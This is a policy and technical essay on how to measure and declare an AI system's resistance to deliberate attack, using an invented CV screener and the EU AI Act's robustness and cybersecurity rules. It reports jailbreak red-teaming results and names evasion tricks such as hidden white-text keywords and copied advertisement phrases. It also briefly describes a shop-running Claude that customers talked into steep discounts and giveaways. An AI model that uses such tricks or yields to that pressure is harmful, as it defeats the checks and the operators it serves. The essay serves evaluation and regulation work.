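GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, lists some of the point ranges. An attack gets 19 points for time if it takes more than six months, 8 for expertise if it needs several kinds of expert, 11 if it needs critical inside knowledge, and 10 if access is difficult. The handbook gives up to 9 for equipment.

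The Common Criteria calculation can also be applied to a CV screener, although such a system would not normally be evaluated under Common Criteria. Suppose someone with some recruitment experience needs two months of applications to find wording that gets through. If the provider adds a match score that applicants can see, a complete beginner needs only a few days.

| Factor | Pass or fail only | With a visible match score |
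|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 1 |
| Expertise | 3 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 1 |

The first version only just reaches the lowest resistance rating, and the second gets no rating. Opportunity scores zero in both because anyone may apply without arousing suspicion.

The general table doesn't suit every product, so some industries have written their own. EURO-MILS, a European research project, adapted the five factors to high-security software. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, treats access to samples of the device as a separate factor, since a physical attack may destroy several of them.

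The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) has evaluators score identification, in which someone discovers the attack, separately from exploitation, in which someone carries it out, and add the two scores. Exploitation can be far easier than identification once someone has published a script online. In the CV example, the first person needs two months, while a friend who copies the successful CV needs an evening. An employer worried about copying should therefore look at the exploitation score alone, because the sum also includes the two months of discovery that the friend skips.

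Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, explains that evaluators assess resistance assuming a specific attack potential, so a Common Criteria rating does not cover stronger attackers. The rating also gives no probability that an attack will succeed. A product that a Moderate attacker defeats every time can get the same rating as one that such an attacker defeats occasionally. The points behind the rating are set by convention, including the choice to score two months of work slightly higher than expert skill, and a different table would put some products in a different band. GlobalPlatform adds that existing methods hardly consider attacks made up of several parts.

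### How biometric testers keep one bad fake visible

Biometric testers report a probability for each kind of attack, which Common Criteria does not provide. ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing whether a fingerprint reader or face scanner can detect presentation attacks, its term for the use of fakes such as a printed photograph or a silicone finger.

The tester first divides the fakes into types, each made in the same way from the same kind of material. For each type, the tester makes several examples, presents them to the device many times and calculates:

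error rate for one type = fakes of that type accepted as genuine / fakes of that type presented

The standard's name for this is the attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER. The tester reports it separately for each type. A single figure for all attackers of a given strength is the highest rate among the types those attackers could use. Another figure gives the share of genuine users whom the scanner wrongly classifies as fakes, because a scanner that rejected everybody would have a perfect APCER.

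In an invented test of a face scanner, the device accepts 20 of 2,000 printed photographs (1%), 4 of 200 videos on a screen (2%) and 60 of 200 silicone masks (30%). The pooled rate is 84 of 2,400, or 3.5%. The tester could push the pooled rate below 2% by printing several thousand more photographs, but the rate for an attacker with a mask would still be 30%.

The CV screener's provider can test by type in the same way. Its false-pass rate averages 2% but is 20% for applicants who copied phrases from the job advertisement. The provider would also measure the rates for CVs with hidden text, translated CVs and CVs rewritten by a chatbot, and would report the highest rate beside the average.

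The standard does not set a maximum error rate, so a device can be sold with a properly measured APCER of 30%. The figure covers only the attack types the tester thought of, and within each type it is an average over the examples that tester managed to make. A more skilled mask-maker might succeed more often. The figure also counts single presentations, but someone alone at a door with a mask can usually try again. Attacks that bypass the camera and feed a false image straight into the software fall outside the standard.

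### What the EU asks of general-purpose models

AI developers have begun to describe attackers too, and EU law pushes the largest of them in that direction. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most capable models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) paraphrases it as requiring these providers to establish cybersecurity and to test the model adversarially with respect to systemic risks. Article 55 doesn't describe an attacker or name a metric.

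The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025 to help providers comply, fills in part of this. Signatories promise to define the threat actors, including outsiders and insiders, that their security measures against model theft should stop. For misuse by ordinary customers, the code calls for safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. Where a risk involves deliberate misuse, evaluators should match the realistic skill of the people who would attempt it.

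Both texts treat resistance as relative to a described attacker, but they let the provider choose the unit for measuring it. The results go to the Commission's AI Office, and no rule requires them to appear in instructions for use like those the buyer of a CV screener receives. Most of what outsiders know about the strength of AI safeguards comes from independent testers and what developers choose to publish.

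### How long AI safeguards last

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures safeguards by how long an expert takes to break them. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers looked for universal jailbreaks that would extract answers about biological misuse from two models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness was enough. The second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new attack. By then, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so recording only whether one existed would have shown no progress.

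Those hours apply to one goal. The institute found that other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to get through on the same model, because developers had put most of their effort into biology. The time needed also differs between providers. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and five hours for others. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, took little time to jailbreak because an attacker can switch off the extra monitoring.

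More recent tests have used other units. In July 2026, FAR.AI measured the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. It defined this as a method that succeeds on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of four models, and then 500 combinations assembled by experts.

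| Model | Random combinations that worked (of 1,000) | Expert combinations that worked (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The random attacker succeeded with 6% of combinations against Grok 4.5, and the expert with 77%. Both figures are correct, and they differ only because the attackers differ. For the two models that withstood the attacks, the cost is a statistical lower bound, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, states that it is "not a certificate of safety". Timm and colleagues left out every method that adapts to the model's replies, although a determined attacker would normally use such methods.

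An improvement in one field can hide a decline in another. The experts found no universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.5, compared with 10 in its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four fields, they found about as many as before or more.

Attack success also depends on whether the attacker can send one message or hold a conversation. Cisco, a maker of network and security equipment, compared the two kinds of attack on 15 models. In conversations, the success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4. It rose by more than 54 percentage points for two other models but fell for three from Amazon. For one Grok model, the success rate in the conversation test was about 45 points lower with its reasoning mode on. A buyer can hardly interpret such a figure without knowing which setting the tester used.

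The newest results give the chance of a break in a single attempt. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put that chance at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on requests about chemical weapons. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions, so these figures apply to an attacker who has a collection of methods that have worked before. After fifty attempts, the chance for Gemini 4 Neon could be anywhere from 5.7% to 95%.

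In 2025 Anthropic reported on two bounty programmes, which pay members of the public for finding a break. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype safeguard, and none found a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more usable version and opened it to the public in February 2025. In this second programme, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours, and within a week four of them had passed all eight levels of the test, one with a universal jailbreak.

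The difference between the 3,000 hours and the UK institute's 7 hours does not show that the prototype was 400 times stronger. Many participants in a bounty are beginners, many repeat what others have tried, and the total combines hours spent working in parallel, not building on each other's work. Figures in hours are therefore comparable only when the description of the attacker includes who spent them.

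### A specimen declaration for the CV screener

The provider of the CV screener could combine these methods, taking success rates over several tries from AI testing, the division by type from biometrics, and the description of the attacker from Common Criteria. To keep the work manageable, it could draw 400 of the 5,000 unsuitable applicants at random and have testers try to get each one past the screener.

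**Every value in this specimen is invented.**

| Entry | Declared level or condition |
|---|---|
| System | CV screener, version 3.2, with the standard pass mark |
| Average false-pass rate | 2.0% (100 of 5,000 unsuitable applicants, one CV each) |
| Highest rate for one type of change | 20% (50 of 250 applicants who copied phrases from the advertisement) |
| Attacker | One unsuitable applicant with a chatbot and no inside knowledge, who sees only pass or fail |
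| Allowed changes | Wording, order, layout and hidden text, but no false qualifications, employers or dates |
| Success | The screener passes the applicant at least once |
| Success within 1 try | 2% (8 of 400; 95% interval 1% to 4%) |
| Success within 10 tries | 24% (96 of 400; 20% to 28%) |
| Success within 50 tries | 38% (152 of 400; 33% to 43%) |
| Testers | Two recruiters and two security testers from an outside firm, 600 hours in total |
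| Test date | September 2027 |
| Not covered | Applicants who pool results or copy a CV that has already got through; anyone with access to the model |
| The figures lapse if | The provider changes the model or the pass mark; applicants can see a score or reasons; the employer uses the screener for other occupations or languages; someone publishes a method that gets CVs through; or 12 months pass |

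The first try is always the applicant's original CV, so the one-try figure estimates the same quantity as the average. After ten tries, the rate is above the 18% that blind tries with a 2% chance each would give, because the testers knew to try copying phrases early. After fifty tries, it is well below the corresponding 64%, because many of the 400 applicants never got through, whatever the testers wrote.

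The rates after ten and fifty tries are also higher than the 12% worst-case figure for the ten pairs of phrases, because the testers could rewrite the whole CV.

An employer can use the table for a rough forecast. If it guesses that 5% of unsuitable applicants make ten tries each and the rest make one, the share who get through at least once is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 24%, or 3.1%. That is just over the provider's 3% limit, which the average alone seemed to meet comfortably.

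The testers got their answers immediately, while real applicants wait weeks. The 600 hours therefore measure the testers' effort but don't show how long a real search would take.

### Objections to attacker-relative figures

A company that wants a good figure can describe a weak attacker, with little skill and few tries, and truthfully report that the attacker failed. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but outsiders cannot tell how strong the attacks in that set are. The 59% figure is compatible with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, because a few successes on scattered requests don't amount to a universal jailbreak, and other safeguards may catch what the model itself fails to refuse.

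When the attacker is described, an employer who reads "one try, no chatbot" can at least see that the test was easy, which an average would hide. It is better still for someone other than the provider to specify the attacker. Common Criteria does this with its bands, FAR.AI by running the same attacks on every company's model, and the draft European standard prEN 18282 by making its own assumptions about attackers. The specified attacker can still be too weak. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI study, reports that low-skill attackers succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time, so there is no need to test stronger ones. A good result against low-skill attackers would be much less conclusive, because stronger attackers might still succeed.

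Any report that says only "no failures found" is open to the objection that perhaps nobody tried very hard to break the system. Timm and colleagues, for example, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with either random or expert combinations of attacks. Yet The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute had developed one in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards afterwards, so the two groups may have tested different versions. Their methods also differed, since Timm and colleagues ran a fixed list of attacks while the institute let experts learn as they went.

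Reporting effort together with outcome partly answers this. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, then by the rule of three at most about 0.3% of such combinations work, and FAR.AI derives its $14,000 figure from a limit of this kind. The European standard *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) defines the evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task in advance, so that a product can't pass because its evaluators stopped too early. A provider could also plant a known weakness in a copy of the screener and see whether the testers find it.

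OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. This shows that the company took the search seriously, but to judge the model's resistance, a reader would also need to know how many jailbreaks the search found and how quickly it was still finding them at the end.

A figure tied to a described attacker becomes outdated as attackers' tools improve, sometimes quickly. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which had previously taken its experts hours by hand. Any figure based on those hours of manual work then became less informative, although no model had changed. Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues accept that successful attacks will occur, and want developers to re-evaluate their safeguards as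 new attacks appear.

The specimen handles ageing with a test date, a 12-month limit and a list of events that end the figure early. The provider can also keep the testers' CVs and run them again on each new version, which takes little effort and catches old weaknesses that have come back. *Security Stress Test* reports that a public jailbreak for the previous model worked unmodified on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which a check of this kind could have caught. Finding new attacks still requires new testers. Average-case figures also go out of date once applicants change how they write, so ageing is a reason to date every declared level rather than to prefer the average.

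Figures can also improve over time. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, fixes them and tests again. This works only while the provider runs the model on its own computers, because nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

**Publishing the figure helps attackers.** A malicious user can see from FAR.AI's cost table which of four models to try first, and FAR.AI warns that attackers compare models to find easier targets. For the CV screener, an unsuitable applicant who reads "38% within 50 tries" might keep going after five rejections. A provider can reduce this risk but not remove it.

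The method helps an attacker most, and the figure doesn't contain it. In the smartcard scheme's terms, an attacker who has only the figure must still do the work of both identification and exploitation, while one who has the published method only has to do the exploitation. Gray Swan keeps its test items private. FAR.AI gave the full transcripts of successful attacks to the companies concerned and published shortened ones. The CV screener's provider could similarly put the rates in the instructions for use and the successful CVs in a file for the authorities. The row on copied phrases needs more care, because it names a trick that anyone can use immediately. Until the provider fixes the weakness, it might label that row "type A" for the employer.

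Keeping the figure secret would protect the screener less than it seems to, because applicants can find out that retrying works by doing it, and they share what they learn. The employer can't learn it that way, and without the figure would have no reason to limit repeat applications or to have a recruiter recheck CVs that closely follow the advertisement.

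## What the AI Act's wording requires when users search for failures

The AI Act may require the provider to measure how well a system holds up when users keep retrying with different inputs. Whether it does depends on a few phrases in Article 15 and on how the Act classifies an applicant who sends fifty versions of a CV. No court has yet applied these phrases to a high-risk system, because the duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

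### An appropriate and consistent level

Article 15(1) requires systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". It contains no number and doesn't mention averages, worst cases or attackers. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) suggests making robustness concrete by asking which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. It notes that a self-driving car needs protection against deliberate attacks, while a model that forecasts the spread of a virus may not.

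For the CV screener, the answers could be "the false-pass rate" and "rewording by applicants who retry". But the provider chooses the metric, and some metrics can hide the problem. When half of all unsuitable applicants copy the job advertisement, the false-pass rate rises from 2% to more than 10%, but recall stays at 96% because it counts only suitable applicants. A provider that measured robustness as the change in recall would therefore find the screener perfectly robust. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, warn of this effect and want standards or Commission guidelines on how providers should choose metrics.

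Under Article 8(1) and Recital 74, whether a level is appropriate depends on the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Image models have public rankings, but CV screening has no comparable ranking for resistance to rewording, so it is hard for a provider to show that its level is normal or for an authority to show that it is too low. The state of the art in testing may be easier to establish. Researchers have known for years that random noise is a poor substitute for a directed search, so a provider would arguably fall short of the state of the art if it used only random typing errors to test a system whose users can search for failures.

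The Act doesn't define "consistently", according to Nolte and colleagues, who suggest that low variance in a metric over time could count as consistent performance. By that test, a false-pass rate that climbs from 2% to 10% is inconsistent, even if the model hasn't changed. A screener that wrongly passed every CV naming a certain university, month after month, would still be consistent. The word therefore supports repeating average-case measurements after sale, but it doesn't by itself require a system to withstand users searching for failing inputs.

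A related rule in Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The rule applies only to systems that continue to learn after sale, so it does not cover a CV screener with a fixed model, even though applicants who see the screener's decisions will write their next CVs differently. Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider may still have to address such a loop under Article 15(1), because the loop can lower accuracy.

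### Accidents in paragraph 4, attacks in paragraph 5

Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". Article 15(5) requires them to be "resilient" against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Nolte and colleagues interpret paragraph 4 as a robustness requirement covering unintended causes, and paragraph 5 as a cybersecurity requirement covering deliberate ones. On this reading, a badly scanned CV would fall under paragraph 4 and a CV with hidden instructions under paragraph 5.

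The AI Act's division between robustness and cybersecurity differs from machine learning usage, where "adversarial robustness" means resistance to deliberate attack. It also differs from the EU's own Cybersecurity Act, which counts any circumstance, event or action that could harm a system as a cyber threat, whether or not anyone intended it. Nolte and colleagues trace the division to the Commission's first draft of the AI Act in 2021. Earlier policy documents had treated resistance to attack as part of robustness, and Recital 27 of the final Act still does.

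The division affects how strict the duty is. Nolte and colleagues read "as resilient as possible" as a higher standard than plain "resilient", so a provider would owe slightly more protection against errors and faults than against attacks. They reason that errors and faults are mostly within the provider's control, while attacks by outsiders are less so.

That justification is weak if control means control over the cause. A provider of factory sensors doesn't decide how hot or dusty the factory gets, and a hospital may replace its X-ray machine without asking the company that sold it a tumour detector. The provider does control how well the system copes with such changes. It has much the same control over search, because it decides what the system shows to people who try to fool it. In the Common Criteria calculation for the CV screener, the provider's choice to add a visible match score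 cut the effort of an attack from 10 points to 1.

A better reason for treating attacks differently is that applicants, unlike heat and dust, adapt to each fix. Nolte and colleagues make this point themselves when explaining why nobody can guarantee complete protection. This difference justifies different evidence for the two duties, and perhaps more modest promises about attacks, but not less effort by the provider.

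The wording is also less clear than they suggest. "As possible" can weaken a promise. A builder who promises to finish "as soon as possible" has committed to less than one who promises to finish by Friday. On that view, "shall be resilient" is the stricter phrase, although the next sentence of paragraph 5 softens it by requiring solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". "As possible" also cannot mean the highest robustness regardless of the effect on other requirements. The second version of the screener, which ignores copied phrases, loses 1.5 points of ordinary accuracy, and Article 9(4) requires an "appropriate balance" between the measures for different requirements. The two standards are probably similar in practice.

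### How much remaining risk is acceptable

Nolte and colleagues think the Act doesn't require complete protection against attacks, since providers can't anticipate every type of attack and attackers find ways around defences. Article 9(5) supports this reading because it requires that the *residual risk*, the risk left after the provider has taken its measures, "is judged to be acceptable". That wording doesn't specify who makes this judgement. In practice the provider decides first, and an authority may disagree later.

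So Article 15 doesn't require a certificate, or a worst-case figure showing that no rewording ever works. But a provider can't accept whatever risk it finds. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce risks through design, "in as far as technically feasible". The provider must then control the risks it can't eliminate, where appropriate, and give the deployer the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training. For the CV screener, the provider could remove the match score, flag CVs that closely follow the advertisement, and tell the employer how quickly retrying succeeds.

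Declaring the level is therefore one of the provider's measures for managing risk. An employer that knows about the 38% success rate within fifty tries can have recruiters recheck the passes, which may make the remaining risk acceptable. A provider that does not disclose this rate has left out a measure that would take almost no effort.

The Act defines *risk* as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and search changes the probability. A provider that multiplies the harm of a false pass by 2% is using the probability for an applicant who tries once. In the invented specimen declaration, the probability is 24% for ten tries and 38% for fifty. The right figure depends on the whole system, because Article 15 applies to systems and not just to the models inside them. If the application portal accepts only ten CVs a year from each person, and people can't easily get around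 the limit, the right figure is 24%.

*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* relates these rules to the safety-law principle that a company must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, a company can normally stop when a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. A provider could then defend leaving a rare weakness that takes months to find, but it would struggle to defend the 20% false-pass rate for copied phrases, because it already knows about that weakness and any applicant can exploit it.

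### Fifty altered CVs

If robustness covers only accidents, and cybersecurity covers only attacks by unauthorised third parties, a deliberate search for failures by an authorised user may fall under neither. Nolte and colleagues don't discuss this gap. They quote Article 15(5) as referring to "malicious third parties", but in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu that phrase is from Recital 76. "Unauthorised" and "malicious" can apply to different people. A researcher who breaks into a system to report its flaws is unauthorised but not malicious, while a dishonest applicant may be malicious but is allowed to apply.

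An unsuitable applicant might send fifty versions of a CV to employers that use the screener. The applicant invents no diplomas, but copies phrases from job advertisements and hides keywords in white text. The Act's wording allows three ways to classify this conduct.

**An attack by an unauthorised third party.** This reading needs four premises:

1. The applicant is a third party. The Act doesn't define the term, but the applicant is neither the provider nor the deployer, so the ordinary meaning fits.
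2. The applicant is unauthorised.
3. The applicant is trying to alter the system's outputs. The applicant changes only the input, but wants a pass in place of a rejection.
4. The applicant exploits a vulnerability. Hidden keywords do this. An honest applicant who describes real experience more clearly does not, since a pass would then be correct.

The second premise is the doubtful one. It fails if "unauthorised" describes access, because the employer invited applications and the applicant used the normal form. If the word describes the act, the premise can hold, because inviting people to apply does not give them permission to deceive the software.

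The list of attacks in Article 15(5) favours the second meaning. It includes adversarial examples, which people often submit through the same channel as everyone else. A provider would have little reason to defend against them if everyone allowed to send an input counted as authorised. Recital 77 also mentions adversarial attacks in connection with "unauthorised third parties". Still, the narrower meaning would cover some attacks on the list. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign to confuse a car has no permission to touch the sign, and someone using a stolen account has no permission to log in.

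An employer could strengthen the premise by adding terms that forbid hidden text and repeat applications. But the provider's legal duty would then depend on terms that each customer writes, which would be strange for a product rule.

The duty to consider measures against adversarial examples concerns "AI specific vulnerabilities", so it matters whether a weakness is specific to AI. Nolte and colleagues propose treating a weakness as AI-specific if replacing the AI model with a non-AI model would remove it. Under this test, hidden instructions to a language model exploit an AI-specific weakness, since a simple keyword counter can't follow instructions. Hidden keywords may not, because they would also work on the keyword counter. The general duty in the first sentence of paragraph 5 would still apply to hidden keywords, as it covers any system vulnerability.

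If the applicant counts as an attacker, the provider needs a figure measured against a specific kind of attacker. To show that its defences suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", the provider has to describe who attacks, what they know and how often they attack. The specimen's figure of 38% within fifty tries is an example.

On one argument, the wrong pass is an error that occurs within the system and results from interaction with a natural person. Article 15(4) contains no word such as "accidental". Nolte and colleagues add that limit when they write that such errors occur "inadvertently". *Recital 75*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, links robustness to undesirable behaviour that may result from "limitations within the systems" as well as from "unexpected situations". If copied phrases can cause a wrong pass, that is a limitation of the screener whether people copy them innocently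 or on purpose.

The structure of the article counts against reading paragraph 4 to cover people who set out to cause errors, because much of paragraph 5 would then be unnecessary. The drafting history also counts against it, since the Commission deliberately moved resistance to attack out of robustness. Neither objection is conclusive. The same event can fall under two duties, and paragraph 5 would still add specific measures and cover attacks, such as data theft, that cause no error.

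If paragraph 4 covers accidents only, the provider can test the screener on bad scans and unusual layouts and declare an average-case figure. If it also covers deliberate retrying, the average must include people who retry. The employer's forecast of 3.1% is such an average, since it assumed that 5% of unsuitable applicants make ten tries each. The 12% worst-case figure for the ten pairs of phrases would be useful either way, because an applicant's reason for choosing a listed wording doesn't affect whether it gets through.

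Article 3(13) defines **reasonably foreseeable misuse** as use that does not accord with the system's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". Article 9 requires providers to evaluate the risks of such misuse. The hidden text fits this definition because it works against the screener's purpose, which is to find suitable applicants, and because people have always tried to make their CVs look better than they are.

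It is less obvious that the applicant *uses* the screener, because under the Act the employer uses it and the applicant is a person it evaluates. One answer is that the definition of misuse isn't limited to deployers. Another is that the employer misuses the screener by relying on it for applicants who retry, which also results from foreseeable human behaviour.

A more serious difficulty is identifying a harm that Article 9 covers, since the article concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An employer that wastes an hour on an unsuitable candidate suffers no such harm, so the provider would have to look for harm to the other applicants. If interviews are limited, each false pass may push out a suitable person who applied honestly, and those who can't afford a CV-writing firm may lose out most often. Whether this amounts to a risk to fundamental rights would depend on the facts.

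Article 9(3) also limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or "adequate technical information". Even if a provider can't stop people from gaming a CV, it can change what applicants see and tell employers what to check. *Risk Management System*, a practical guide from aai-institute, goes further and interprets Article 9 as requiring a risk assessment for use outside the intended purpose by a malicious actor.

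To assess misuse, the provider has to estimate how many people will search and how often they will succeed, as in the 3.1% forecast. Article 9 doesn't require the provider to publish that estimate, but Article 13 requires the instructions for use to name foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected levels. On any of the three readings, a provider that knows retrying raises the success rate from 2% to 38% should therefore mention retrying in the instructions, even if it gives no figures.

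The attack reading seems the most convincing for tricks such as hidden text, mainly because Article 15(5) lists adversarial examples. The misuse reading can also apply. An applicant who honestly rewords an application to make a real qualification easier to see has neither attacked nor misused the screener. If the screener still makes mistakes about such applicants, these are ordinary errors under Article 15(4).

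### When the searcher is a user

A much simpler answer would be that the Act requires protection against everyone. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes robustness under Article 15 as the ability to keep working as intended when "users or third parties" deliberately try to get around a system's safeguards. Unlike Nolte and colleagues, the paper treats deliberate attempts as a matter of robustness as well as cybersecurity, and it includes users. On this view, it makes no difference whether the applicant had permission.

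This is the more sensible rule, because a wrong pass does the same damage whoever caused it, but it has less support as an interpretation of the Act. They quote Article 15(5), which doesn't contain the word "users", and they don't explain why it would cover users. They could rely on the broader wording of paragraph 4, but a critic could object that paragraph 5 deals with attacks separately.

Gardhouse and colleagues also give a good example of why users matter. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office, and employees talked it into steep discounts. When an improved version ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. None of these customers had broken into anything. They were the people the system was there to serve, and they kept talking until it gave in. (A vending machine is unlikely to be a high-risk system,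 so Article 15 would probably not apply to it.)

Two more cases test the readings on people who have clearer permission than a job applicant. In the first, a recruiter at the employer runs different versions of a friend's CV through the screener until one passes. In the second, a bank uses a chatbot to question customers and assess their creditworthiness, a use the Act treats as high-risk. A customer keeps rephrasing their answers until the chatbot gives a good rating.

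| Person | Unauthorised third party? | Source of an error through interaction? | Reasonably foreseeable misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | A third party, but unauthorised only if the word describes the act | Yes, if deliberate acts count | Probably, if applying counts as using the system |
| Employer's recruiter | Doubtful, because the recruiter works for the deployer | Yes, if deliberate acts count | Yes |
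| Bank's customer | Probably, if the terms of use forbid manipulation | Yes, if deliberate acts count | Yes |

The recruiter fits Article 15(5) worst, because someone who works for the deployer and has a valid login is hardly a *third* party, even if helping a friend is plainly against the employer's rules. The misuse reading fits much better, because the recruiter does use the system, and against its purpose. The harm is also easier to see if the friend takes another candidate's place.

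A figure for the recruiter would need its own threat model. The recruiter gets immediate answers and can make fifty tries in an afternoon. The specimen's testers also got immediate answers, so they resemble the recruiter more than they resemble a real applicant. The employer is responsible for part of the defence, since it must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that its staff follow the instructions for use. Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, and Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must also take organisational measures. A provider can partly address this by recommending in the instructions that the employer log repeated runs of the same CV.

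The bank's customer has an account and permission to chat, but Nolte and colleagues say that jailbreaks belong more naturally with cybersecurity. People who jailbreak a chatbot are often ordinary customers, so this position makes sense only if permission to use a system doesn't cover every use of it. By the same logic, the job applicant who uses hidden text should also count as unauthorised. For the customer, the provider would declare jailbreak success within a stated number of messages or conversations, since a single-message test would miss the rephrasing.

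Gardhouse and colleagues raise another problem that applies to all three people. The attacks listed in Article 15(5) involve tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points, but some misuse consists of actions that each look harmless. Each of the fifty CVs may look like an ordinary application. A provider that checks inputs individually could have measures against every listed attack and still miss the pattern.

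### Guidance from the Commission

Under the Act, the Commission must write guidelines on applying Article 15, which could clarify who counts as unauthorised. By early December 2026 it had apparently not published any. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), from May, the Commission addresses only whether a system is high-risk and promises further guidelines on the requirements themselves. Such guidelines don't bind the courts. According to the draft, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

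Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published separate guides on robustness and cybersecurity. The chapter on adversarial attacks is in the *Cybersecurity guideline*, which matches the division that Nolte and colleagues describe. The *Robustness guideline* is not legally binding and is meant to help providers until harmonised standards are ready.

Measurement work under Article 15(2) has not got far either. The Commission, together with metrology bodies (the organisations responsible for reliable measurement), must "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Recital 74 mentions EU law on weighing and measuring instruments as a model. The closest work comes from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service. Its *AI benchmarking* (2025) draws on a review of about 110 studies to give nine reasons for caution about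 AI benchmarks, including problems in their design and use. In October 2025 the centre also released six outside studies on general-purpose models. It did not present either project as work under Article 15(2).

Even a full programme might not cover repeated search. Article 15(2) lists accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but doesn't mention cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues' division implies that an applicant who searches for failures is a cybersecurity problem. If so, the Commission has a clear mandate to encourage better ways of measuring the 2%, but a much less certain one for the 38%.

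## What the draft standards tell providers to measure

Harmonised standards could settle much that Article 15 leaves open, because a standard can specify the test, the attacker and the number of tries. But the European standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are all unfinished, and the existing drafts would give employers different kinds of figures.

### Where the drafts stand

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards at the European Commission's request and is behind schedule. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission later reported that they found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fit together. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be ready by the end of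 2026.

The cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, is the furthest along. CEN and CENELEC released it for comment on 7 May 2026 and plan to publish the final version on 12 January 2027.

The standards for accuracy and robustness are further behind. Both topics were originally covered by Part 2 of the AI trustworthiness framework (prEN 18229). The German standards institute's catalogue still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a standard on transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, lists Part 2 as "Transparency" and includes no part on accuracy or robustness. On 4 August 2026, CEN/CENELEC began separate projects for accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5).

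Part 2 took about 16 months to go from project start to a German draft dated January 2027. At that pace, Parts 4 and 5 would reach the same stage in December 2027, the month the duties for CV screeners start. They may move faster if the drafters can reuse text from the old Part 2.

### What a provider can rely on meanwhile

Following a standard gives a provider the presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has cited that standard in the Official Journal. The Commission had cited none for the AI Act when it answered questions from the European Ombudsman in February 2026. CEN and CENELEC have published EN 18286, the quality-management standard, but publication alone doesn't create the presumption. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, so a company can meet it and still sell a screener that is easy to fool.

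The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if standards fall short. In February it had no plans to do so, though it said it might issue guidance to fill the gap.

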